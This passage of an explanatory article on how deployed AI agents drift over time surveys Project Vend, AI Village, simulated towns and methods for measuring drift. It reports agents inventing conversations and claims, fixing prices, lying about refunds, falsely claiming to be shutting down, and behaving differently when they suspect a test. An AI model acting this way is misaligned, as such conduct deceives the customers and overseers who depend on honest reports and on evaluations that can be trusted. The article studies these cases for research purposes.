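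Andon proposed a real version to Anthropic, which provided space in its San Francisco office. The shop in Project Vend began as a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the name Claudius, kept notes and dealt with customers on Slack.

The customers soon did things that nobody had scripted. Anthropic reports that one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others followed, and Claudius began selling metal cubes for less than it had paid. Employees also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were entitled to its 25% staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to eliminate the codes, but it was offering them again within days. Claudius had been generous from the start, so this was a failure to maintain a correction rather than a drift into generosity.

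On 31 March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon employee called Sarah. When a real employee objected, it threatened to find another company to restock the shop, and then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the fictional home address of the Simpsons. The next morning, it promised to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff reminded it that it was a language model, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then realised that it was April Fool's Day, recorded an imaginary meeting in which security told it the whole thing had been a joke, and went back to work.

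Claudius's confusion lasted about a day, so it was instability rather than drift. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered it or why it ended. Claudius had discovered that its instructions were partly false, since they described email and it was really using Slack. Andon was also posing as the wholesaler, so the real shop was partly a simulation. With only one run, nobody can tell whether another copy would have become confused in the same week.

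Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase, in which the company moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It also gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser and a record of what each item had cost, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss became rare. But Anthropic had changed several things at once, and its employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts, so the improvement can't be attributed to any single cause.

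Another change was the addition of a second agent, Seymour Cash, as Claudius's manager. Discounts then fell by about 80%. However, Cash approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, and the number of refunds tripled. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

The two agents sometimes chatted all night and ended up exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic notes that this resembles the spiritual bliss attractor from its laboratory tests. This is a rare case of a pattern from a controlled test later appearing in a working business. In those tests, the pattern was much less common when the model had a task. Here it evidently occurred despite a sales target, and more forceful prompting eventually stopped it.

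Employees then tried other tricks. One persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a particular name for the new manager. Claudius confused naming the manager with choosing one, and announced a member of staff as the actual CEO.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* that by June 2026, Petersson thought humans could hardly run the office machine better. But Vendo, another of Andon's agents, had new problems when about 25 journalists from *Fortune* placed orders with it. It rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery, but it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the event. Petersson blames the number of simultaneous requests. A test with one customer at a time would have missed this problem, and in a permanent shop the false records could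 have misled the agent for much longer.

Newer models in the simulation have had nearly the opposite problem to Claudius's generosity. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview formed price cartels and lied about refunds, whereas Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and did so less often. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 went back to deceptive negotiating. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 earned a record average balance of $11,182 while inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

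This comparison doesn't show that simulations make agents greedy, because Claudius ran on older models and had no rival agents. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from training to be helpful. Still, an owner who planned a real shop using only the simulated results might guard against fraud but overlook the discounts.

Andon's shop in San Francisco ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 between March and June 2026, so its suppliers could have mistaken differences between successive models for behavioural drift.

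### When a model suspects a test

In one of Petersson's examples from Vending-Bench, Claude Fable 5 considered withholding a refund for a faulty item because the customer was only simulated. It might have refunded a real customer. Models that suspect a test may instead behave better if they expect somebody to check the result.

In either case, the measured rate of misbehaviour is a mixture:

m = q·m₁ + (1 − q)·m₀.

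Here q is the share of cases the model treats as a test, m₁ is how often it misbehaves in those cases, and m₀ is how often it misbehaves in the others. Suppose m₁ is 2% and m₀ is 10%. If the model treats 80% of laboratory cases and 10% of public ones as tests, it will misbehave in 3.6% of laboratory cases and 9.2% of public ones. The agent would seem to have become much worse after its release, although nothing about it had changed. If m₁ and m₀ were swapped, as in the refund example, the laboratory figure would be 8.4% and the public one 2.8%.

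Putting an agent in the real world doesn't bring q to zero. AI Village's agents sent real emails and raised real money, but by late 2025 they assumed more often than before that they were in training or a test. Gemini 3 Pro referred in its reasoning to the date "in this simulation". If an agent writes such a remark in its memory and rereads it every day, q could rise over time, and its behaviour would then drift because its notes described real people as simulated. These examples don't show how common such suspicions are or how often they change what an agent does.

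### The AI Village with and without the public

Between April and December 2025, AI Village gave 19 models a series of 16 goals, such as raising money or building an audience. Members of the public could join the agents' chat until the organisers closed it to them around the middle of the year, partway through a contest to sell merchandise.

While people could chat with them, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and got 23 people to attend an event in a San Francisco park. After people could no longer chat, the agents recruited 39 people for an experiment, though it lacked a control group, and their most popular newsletter gained 98 subscribers in a week. The agents could evidently do a lot without people in the chat, but they still dealt with the public, since viewers of the project were often their customers and readers.

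The organisers repeated the fundraiser in 2026 with newer models and a closed chat, and the agents raised only $510. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) thinks this was mainly because fewer people were interested in following along, since viewers had been the main donors in 2025. The novelty had also worn off. The agents had just spent a week on networks for other agents, and they then aimed most of their appeals at AIs, which rarely have money to give.

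Neither comparison shows how the public affected the agents' character. Testing that would have required giving the agents the same questions and tasks shortly before and after the chat closed, while keeping their models and goal the same.

The habits of AI Village's agents are better documented. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 neglected their goals to work on spreadsheets, sometimes for weeks. The Claude agents got the most done but exaggerated. They tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims, for example about partnerships with charities. The Gemini agents tended to assume that their computers were broken. AI Village says these habits override explicit instructions "over time", which sounds like drift. But it ran only one copy of each model, and each copy had its own memories, so a habit could come from the model or from something that happened to that copy.

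The case of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows why it is hard to separate a model's tendencies from the effects of an agent's memory. The agent kept misclicking while trying to list a product for sale and recorded each failure in its memory as a fault in the website. Those notes led it to expect more faults and to blame the website for the next misclick too. It was convinced for two weeks that it was trapped, and published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". AI Village raises the question of whether a fresh copy would have developed the same pattern. The other Gemini agents' behaviour suggests that the model has a tendency to blame the computer, but the notes probably made that tendency much stronger.

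The organisers had to help the agent out of this state, with what they call possibly the first "AI mental health intervention". Later, the agents gave one another "therapy nudges", reminders to stop looping and check where a problem came from. Such help adds new evidence to a context that otherwise contains only the agent's own account. Claudius's recovery was stranger because it coincided with an explanation that Claudius had made up.

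A later agent, Gemini 3.1, kept a long list of discussion threads to avoid in order to prevent "context collapse within the simulation". Tekofsky traced this to a sensible note. The agent had seen other agents talking in circles and marked the threads so that it would not join in, but when its memory was compressed, the note became a warning about its sanity. Laboratory studies had already shown that summaries distort memories. In the Village, such a distortion changed an agent's daily routine, and the organisers could explain the change only because they still had the earlier version of the note.

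### Five simulated towns

Emergence AI, a company that builds agents, tried to combine the length of a field study with the controls of an experiment. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns that each ran for 15 days with ten agents. The towns had the same roles, tools and starting resources, and the same rules against violence, theft, arson and deception. Agents needed energy to survive, kept several kinds of memory and could vote on proposals. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used all four.

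The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's own report, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the deceptions are those Akkil and colleagues could confirm from the towns' records.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture | 3 | 352 | 12 |

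A test that counted only violence, theft and arson would have given the Claude town a perfect score. But its agents often told others that they had run out of credits and would shut down, when they still had credits. The count of 18 deceptions excludes 11 more that agents had declared as experiments.

Most of these differences are between models, and they don't show that any agent drifted. The Grok town died out in about four days, so its violence began early. In the Gemini town, crimes accumulated at a nearly constant rate, which would have risen if the agents had been getting more violent. In the mixed town, the count rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest this could be a sign of growing restraint, but the company's report contains a simpler explanation, that seven of the ten agents had died.

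The comparison between the mixed town and the others is more relevant to drift. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but 0.4% in the mixed one. Claude agents broke them more often in the mixed town, with 3 violations in 8,168 actions compared with none in their own. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift" and argue that an agent's conduct depends partly on its neighbours. The company's report goes further and describes the Claude agents as having "adopted coercive tactics".

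Three violations are not much to base this on. Two Claude agents took those 8,168 actions, so ten working at the same pace would have taken about 41,000 and, at the same rate, broken the rules about 15 times. Zero looks like a real difference from 15, but one agent committed all three violations, possibly in one incident, and the other committed none. Even the totals are uncertain, since Akkil and colleagues count 237 violations in the mixed town and the company counts 352 crimes.

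Emergence AI ran each town several times and found the same broad pattern, but its figures come from one run per town. Akkil and colleagues present these figures as illustrations and make no causal claims about the models. The towns also had no human residents, so they provide no evidence about how a crowd of strangers would affect the same agents.

### Replaying public events in the laboratory

Public runs produce surprising behaviour that nobody would probably have designed a test for, such as an agent running a shop claiming to wear a blazer, or a memory summary turning a note about boring threads into a threat. Anthropic started Project Vend partly because simulations "only get you so far". But it is hard to draw conclusions from something that happened once, to an agent whose model and tools have since changed. AI Village calls its own observations existence proofs, meaning that they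 show a behaviour is possible without showing how common it is.

Petersson calls this the "N=1 problem", and Andon has begun to copy real situations into simulations and rerun them. In June 2026, a listener asked DJ Gemini for the song "Erika", and the station played it. Other listeners explained that it was a marching song of the Nazi-era German army, and the agent apologised on air. Andon then replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused.

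A model that agrees half the time could have either agreed or refused in the original broadcast. The 25 refusals in a row are reassuring, but they are still consistent with a model that would agree up to about 11% of the time. A replay also covers only one decision. It can't show how a station would have changed over the next month if it had refused, because the real listeners would have responded differently. Replays are still a sensible compromise, because they let testers repeatedly test a situation that arose in public and that no tester had thought of.

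It is less clear whether laboratory tests can predict which agents will drift in public. None of the projects above scored an agent's drift in the laboratory and then compared the score with that agent's later behaviour in public. The overnight chats between Claudius and its manager come closest, but they match a theme that appeared in a test, not a drift score. Akkil and colleagues argue that nobody can confidently apply the results of short, isolated tests to deployed agents until someone has measured how much behaviour differs between the two timescales.

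To check whether a test score predicts drift after release, researchers would need to test a range of agents, release them to similar audiences and see whether those with the highest scores changed most. With five agents, the correlation between score and change would have to be above about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, while with twenty agents 0.44 would be enough. Owners would also have to leave all the agents unchanged for months, which they might be reluctant to do if an agent started insulting customers.

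## How drift is observed and measured over time

The method for measuring an agent's drift depends mostly on the observer's access. A member of the public sees only the agent's posts. A researcher with permission to question the agent can give it a probe (a fixed question or task) and repeat it months later. The owner can also read the agent's files, and anyone who runs the model on their own computers can look at its activations.

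| Access | Input | Calculation | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public posts | Dated posts and replies | Word and topic counts, embedding distance, divergence between periods, change-point detection | How much the posts changed, and when | Mistaking a change in the audience for a change in the agent |
| Permission to ask questions | Answers to the same probes on different dates | Difference between two rates and its standard error | Change in the response to a given message | Too few probes, or a judge that has changed |
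| Files | Logs, old versions and snapshots | Comparison of versions, and reruns with one thing changed | When the stored text changed, and what difference it made | Mistaking an edit for a change in behaviour |
| Weights | Activations while the model processes fixed texts | Position along a direction linked to a trait | Strength of the trait inside the model | Mistaking a change in activations for a change in behaviour |

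### Public posts

The simplest method is to count how often something appears, as Andon did with the phrase "Stay in the manifest". Anyone can check the count, but the result depends on what the observer chooses to count. An observer who picks words after reading an agent's strangest posts will almost always find that those words became more common. It is fairer to pick the words from a random half of the posts and count them in the other half.

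Embeddings can be used to measure drift without a list of words. The observer averages the embeddings of the posts from each of two periods and takes 1 minus the cosine similarity between the averages as the distance. This mostly detects changes of subject and can miss other changes completely. For example, an agent that starts to alternate between flattery and insults might keep the same average embedding.

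An observer can also sort posts by subject and compare the shares. If p and q are the shares in two periods and m is the average of the two, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m).

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between two periods is 0 if each subject's share of the posts is the same in both, and 1 bit if the periods have no subject in common. Suppose an agent's posts were 60% software, 30% jokes and 10% politics in its first week, and 40%, 30% and 30% in its tenth. The divergence is about 0.05 bits. With only 20 posts a week, two weeks from an unchanged agent would differ by about 0.04 bits on average, so 0.05 would be weak evidence of drift. With 100 posts a week, that average would be below 0.01 bits.

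Both calculations compare periods that the observer has picked. Change-point detection searches for the date of the change. One common version keeps a running sum of how far each day's value exceeds the normal level:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k).

Here xₜ could be the percentage of rude replies on day t, with μ as the baseline and k as an allowance for noise. Suppose the baseline is 5%, the allowance is 2 points and the alarm threshold is 10. If the rate rises to 9% and stays there, the sum grows by about 2 a day and sets off the alarm after about five days. A single day at 14% adds 7, which is not enough to set off the alarm, and the sum then falls by about 2 a day once the rate returns to the baseline.

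Knowing when an agent's behaviour changed helps narrow down the cause. On Moltbook, an alarm in early March would have suggested the site's new checklist as a possible cause. But none of these methods holds constant what people write to the agent, so an agent that has always answered rudeness with rudeness will seem to have become ruder when more hostile people start writing to it.

The measure of predictability from Hafez and colleagues, mentioned earlier, uses both sides of the conversation. For each message A, it is

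ε = I(A; S′ | S) / H(S′ | S),

where S and S′ are the other side's messages before and after it. H is the uncertainty about S′ once S is known, and I is the part of that uncertainty that A removes. If an agent began to ignore what people wrote, their messages would become less useful for predicting its replies, and ε would fall. When the researchers swapped messages for others from the same conversation, ε fell by 87% to 92%, so it does depend on which message came before the reply. However, in most of their conversations between a person and a model, they could not distinguish it from chance in both directions. They have not tested it on any known case of drift.

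### A detector that reads the prompts

Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, presents a drift detector for people who use a model over the internet and can't see its activations. The program runs alongside a coding agent and holds a list of "anchors", short sentences that describe good or bad habits. Whenever the user writes a prompt, the program calculates

score = s⁺ − s⁻,

where s⁺ is the prompt's average similarity to the three closest good anchors and s⁻ is the same for the bad ones. If the score falls below −0.032, the program adds a warning to the agent's context.

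Wang measures accuracy as the chance that a random good prompt scores higher than a random bad one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Anchors written as general maxims reached 0.51. Rewriting them as first-person descriptions of a task raised this to 0.79, and a better embedding model raised it to 0.84. Wang then added ten anchors based on prompts the detector had misjudged, and accuracy on the same set of prompts rose to 0.92, a figure Wang acknowledges is contaminated. The abstract gives 0.83 for new prompts from real sessions, but in the section on that test Wang promises to publish the result later.

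A more basic problem is that the detector scores only prompts, not the agent's replies. The same prompt gets the same score whether or not the agent has changed, so the score cannot measure drift in the sense used here. At most, it can indicate that a conversation is becoming risky.

The warnings also did little. Across 20 prompts and six models, the average score for good behaviour rose from 0.83 to 0.84, well within random variation. The score for not inventing past agreements rose more, from 0.80 to 0.87, but this increase would not be statistically significant after the usual correction for testing four behaviours.

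### Repeated probes

Someone who can question the agent can keep the message fixed. Suppose the agent refuses 5% of a set of harmless requests at launch and 9% six months later. With n probes each time and an average rate p of 7%, the difference in standard errors is

z = (0.09 − 0.05) / √(2p(1 − p)/n).

With 200 probes each time, z is about 1.6. An unchanged agent would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence of drift. With 1,000 probes each time, z is about 3.5, and an unchanged agent would show such a gap in about one in 2,000 comparisons.

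This calculation treats the probes as independent, and they often aren't. The 1,000 probes might be 100 questions in ten wordings each. If the changes in the answers correlate at 0.3 between wordings of the same question, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, and z falls to about 1.8. Frequent testing also causes false alarms, about one every 20 weeks if an unchanged agent is tested weekly at the 5% level.

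*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measures two traits, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, using 30 questions on each trait and six paraphrases of each question. Its uncertainty estimates treat each question and its paraphrases as a single unit. Every model answered the full set twice with nothing changed in between, so any difference was noise. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval for the difference wrongly excluded zero for 2 of 40 model versions, the number expected by chance.

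Kaplan also calculates the smallest change a study can reliably detect. A change has to be 2.8 standard errors for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level. In the refusal example, that is about 7 points with 200 probes and 3 points with 1,000. The smaller study could easily miss a real rise of 4 points, so a finding of "no significant drift" would be weak evidence that behaviour was stable.

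Kaplan produced the changes by fine-tuning models on harmful medical advice, so they aren't drift as defined here. However, the same unmodified model gave results up to about 3 points apart on different servers, so the effect of changing an agent's server could be mistaken for a small drift.

Reasoning can hide a large change in behaviour. After training on data that was 75% harmful, Qwen3.5-9B was tested on self-interest. When it reasoned first, it gave acceptable answers 1.2 points less often than a control, which is within the noise. When it answered directly, the gap was 30.4 points. Probes should therefore use the agent's normal reasoning setting, and ideally the other setting too, in case the owner later turns reasoning off to save money.

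In a test closer to an agent rereading its own output, Kaplan filled the context with 100 earlier exchanges in which the model appeared to have given harmful advice. This caused little or no shift, but the model reasoned before it answered, which could have hidden a change here too.

The probes should go to copies of the agent restored from a snapshot. A live agent stores the question and its answer, and after a few months of the same odd question, it might write itself a note about the pattern. Each probe needs a fresh copy so that one answer can't affect the next. The copies also need simulated tools, since a copy with a working email account can send real emails.

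### Judges that change

Researchers often have another model judge the answers, and the judge may also change. Suppose it recognises 90% of refusals and mistakes 2% of other answers for refusals. An agent that refuses 5% of requests then appears to refuse 6.4%. If an update makes the judge mistake 6% of other answers for refusals, the same agent appears to refuse 10.2%.

The remedy is to save the old answers and have one version of the judge score old and new answers together, in random order and without dates. Constant errors still shrink the measured difference, so Kaplan is only partly right that a judge's biases cancel out in such a comparison if they stay the same. With the first judge above, a real rise from 5% to 9% looks like a rise of 3.5 points.

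In Kaplan's tests, the judge caused only 2% to 16% of the variability, so asking more questions would help more than finding a better judge. That may not hold for tone, since the graders of long coding sessions disagreed about it. In that study, Ding and colleagues also checked for drift without a judge, by testing whether the model still followed a simple output format and by measuring six features of each reply. Replies that stood out on these features were more often ones the judge had scored as drifted.

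### Time to the first failure

Two rates show that behaviour changed between two dates, but not when. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, follows many agents until each one first fails. The share that has not failed by step t is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁)(1 − d₂/n₂) … (1 − dₜ/nₜ),

where nᵢ is the number of agents still going before step i and dᵢ is the number that fail at it. This is the Kaplan–Meier curve, named after a different Kaplan. It can include agents that had not failed when the study ended, which a simple average of failure times would have to leave out.

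The largest study of this kind is *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The researchers gave agents a version of the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment about patience. At each of 20 steps, an agent could eat its marshmallow or keep waiting to receive two at the end. The study covers 84,540 runs with eight models, most of them small and now old, under 64 combinations of conditions. About 82% of agents waited to the end. Agents were most likely to eat the marshmallow at the first step, when 6.2% did so.

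Agents in the public condition saw other agents' recent actions, while those in the private condition did not. The proportion that waited was 82.7% in public and 82.2% in private, and the odds of eating at any given step were nearly the same (odds ratio 0.99, p = 0.514). The agents' stated reasons differed more. Of those that ate in public, 5.0% cited what others were doing, compared with none in private, and 7.7% cited fatigue, compared with 13.4% in private. Instructing agents to play a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds of eating by 8.65, a far larger effect than letting them see others' actions.

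This result provides little evidence about the effect of a human audience, because no people watched or replied. The pooled figure could also hide opposite effects in different models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe one of the eight models, DeepSeek 3.1, as sensitive to context. They do not present the task as a stand-in for deployment.

A final survival rate also can't show whether the risk grows. A constant 1% risk at every step would leave 82% of agents after 20 steps, almost exactly the observed share. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore also model the hazard h(t), the chance of failing at step t for an agent that has lasted that long:

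log[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = αₜ + Xβ.

The αₜ terms let the risk vary by step, and β gives the effects of the conditions X. Overall, the risk was highest at the start and then low, although it rose again near the end for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. If some agents are impatient and others are not, the impatient ones drop out first, so the average risk falls even if no agent becomes steadier.

Some of the reported timing figures are inconsistent. Agents that waited to the end contribute 0.824 × 20, or about 16.5 steps, to the average waiting time. The reported average is 16.47, which leaves nothing for the agents that failed, yet the median failure reportedly came at about step 17. At least one of these figures must be wrong or use a different definition.

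### Logs and version histories

An owner can compare two versions of an identity file line by line and look in the log for the conversation that came just before an edit. This shows what changed, but not whether it affected the agent's behaviour. To test for such effects, *DriftGuard* (2026) intervenes on a single memory and compares the agent's actions. If the next action uses a different tool, details or sequence of steps, it counts as action drift. Outcome drift, measured separately, covers effects on security and on the rest of the task. The distinction is useful because an agent may search for a flight with different words and still book the same one.

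Springdrift (Brady, 2026) is a harness designed to keep the records that such investigations need. It has ten stores for things such as facts, tasks and emails. In normal operation, it adds entries to these stores without overwriting or deleting any. It works out the current state by replaying the entries in order, so an investigator could stop the replay at an earlier date. A separate log records every model call, tool use and safety decision, and links each to its cycle. The harness also saves versions of the whole folder in git.

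Even with such a record, investigators need to be careful when recovering an earlier state. Springdrift's confidence in a stored fact halves every 30 days by default, and the harness calculates the reduced value only when it reads the fact. An investigator who opened a 60-day-old fact today would see a quarter of the confidence it had when the agent first used it.

Brady ran one agent for one operator over 23 days and recorded 24,035 entries in its cycle log. The agent diagnosed some of its own bugs, but Brady did not compare its later behaviour with a baseline, so the trial does not show how much the agent drifted. A log also can't guarantee an exact rerun, because a model can answer the same input differently and its developer may have retired it. Springdrift shows the agent a summary of its recent successes and failures in every cycle. The summary may help the agent, but it also means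 the measurements can change the agent's behaviour.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) recommends monitoring the model's written reasoning, which logs often contain, because a change may not show in the outputs. For example, an agent might keep approving 73% of credit applications while its reasons shift in a way that a fraudster could exploit. Standard tests on the approval rate would not detect this. In the marshmallow experiment, however, the agents' stated reasons changed between private and public conditions while their failure rate did not. A shift in stated reasons is therefore a good reason to run further tests, but it is weak evidence of drift by itself.

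### The Agent Stability Index

Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, combines twelve measures into one score for groups of agents that work together. They cover consistency of replies and reasoning (R), use of tools (T), coordination between agents (C), and behavioural boundaries (B), which include errors and how often a person has to step in. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfectly stable. With R, T, C and B as the averages of their three measures, the index is

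ASI = 0.30R + 0.25T + 0.25C + 0.20B.

Rath calculates it over 50 interactions at a time and reports drift when it stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

A single score like this can stay high during a serious failure. If people were constantly correcting the agents, so that B fell to zero, and everything else stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.80 and would not trigger an alarm.

From 847 simulated workflows, Rath projects that drifting systems complete 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, a relative drop of 42%, and that they need human intervention about three times as often. These figures were not measured on deployed agents. Most of the paper makes this clear, but its limitations section mentions observation windows of up to 18 months and data from enterprise applications, which makes the results sound like those of a field study. The size of the drop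 depends on the assumptions built into the simulation. The comparison is also partly circular, because the rate of human intervention is one of the measures used to decide which systems count as drifting.

### The snapshot experiment

An owner who has changed the model can use snapshots to separate the effect of the new model from that of accumulated memory. As in the test proposed for DJ Gemini, the old and new models each run with an empty memory and with the accumulated one, and all four combinations get the same probes. "Empty" here means the files as they were at launch, so the agent keeps its original instructions. These are invented refusal rates:

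| | Empty memory | Accumulated memory |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 9% |
| New model | 6% | 20% |

The new model adds 1 point with an empty memory, and the accumulated memory adds 4 points with the old model. Both changes together add 15, so the remaining 10 come from the combination, as in the Grok example. Only the 4 points are drift by the definition used here, but comparing the live agent with its launch version would have given 15.

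The 10-point remainder is harder to measure than a simple difference because it contains the noise of all four rates. Its standard error is about 4.2 points with 200 probes per combination and 1.9 points with 1,000. A careful experimenter would run one combination twice to check the noise, keep the harness the same throughout, and test a memory of the same length filled with neutral text. If the neutral text raised refusals just as much, the cause would be the memory's length rather than its content.

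The closest published experiment is by Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*. In 5,760 runs, they put three open-weight models under pressure to break workplace rules. Each model ran with a persona and a memory, without either, and again with both in a new session to measure noise. The persona and memory made one model much more compliant but barely affected the other two. Some, but not all, switches between models changed behaviour by more than the noise. When asked beforehand, all three models answered that they would follow the rules, so a test based on the agents' self-reports would have found no difference.

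However, the memory in this experiment consisted of three short entries that Kang and colleagues had written, all about resisting pressure to cut corners. None of it had built up through operation, so the experiment did not measure drift. They also removed the persona and the memory together, so it is unclear which of them mattered.

### Activations

A researcher with access to the weights can track a trait through the model's activations, as Lu and colleagues did with the assistant axis. This gives a number for each trait without a judge. Because the weights stay fixed, a test text processed alone always produces essentially the same activations, so the researcher has to run the test texts together with the agent's accumulated context to detect drift.

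Kaplan compared activations with behaviour in the fine-tuned models. In Llama 3.1 8B, both changed together as the share of harmful training data rose. In Qwen, the activations also changed steadily, but the answers it gave after reasoning hardly changed until the share reached 90%. Kaplan concludes that the activations showed a change that reasoning had kept out of the answers. But Kaplan measured the activations with reasoning switched off, and the answers changed in that setting too. The mismatch may therefore reflect the difference between the two settings more than a difference between activations and behaviour. Measuring activations while the model reasons would help to settle this.

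Anyone who holds a model's weights can also check that the file hasn't changed, which rules out an unannounced change of model, but customers of a hosted model usually can't. Kaplan cites an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

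### Missing posts and the people in the logs

Owners and platforms delete posts, often the worst ones. Suppose the share of rude posts rises from 5% to 9%, but the owner deletes half of the rude ones before a researcher collects them. The visible share is then 4.7%, and the agent appears slightly politer than at launch. A researcher who knows how many posts are missing can calculate upper and lower limits for the true share. With 45 rude posts among 900 visible ones and 100 missing, it lies between 4.5% and 14.5%. Saving posts as they appear avoids most of the problem, but it also preserves posts that people may have wanted to remove.

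The people who talk to an agent can also change over time. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reviews how researchers study the effects of chatbots on people over weeks or months. Randomised trials can isolate the effect of one version of a chatbot, but participants drop out, and those who stay may talk differently because they know researchers are recording them. The main alternatives are field studies and simulated users. The review recommends against treating a model as a human-like subject for psychological questionnaires.

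Long-term changes in users can look like drift in an agent. If a regular visitor grows lonelier over several months, an unchanged agent will probably answer them differently, and a log of its replies would seem to show drift. Fixed probes avoid this mistake because they give the agent the same prompts each time. To find out whether the agent had contributed to the visitor's loneliness, a researcher would also need to measure changes in the visitor.

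A complete log of a public agent contains the words of many people who never agreed to take part in a study. Removing their names often doesn't protect them, because anyone can search for a public post by its text. Researchers who keep only counts and scores can't rescore old answers if the judge changes. Deleting one person's messages from a snapshot, as privacy law may require, changes the agent that researchers are trying to rerun. Brady plans to publish Springdrift's logs in redacted form, which protects people better but makes some decisions harder to reconstruct.

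One compromise is to restrict access to the full logs and publish only the agent's answers to probes that the researchers wrote. Someone would still have to read those answers before publication, because a copy of the agent with months of memory may repeat what a member of the public told it.
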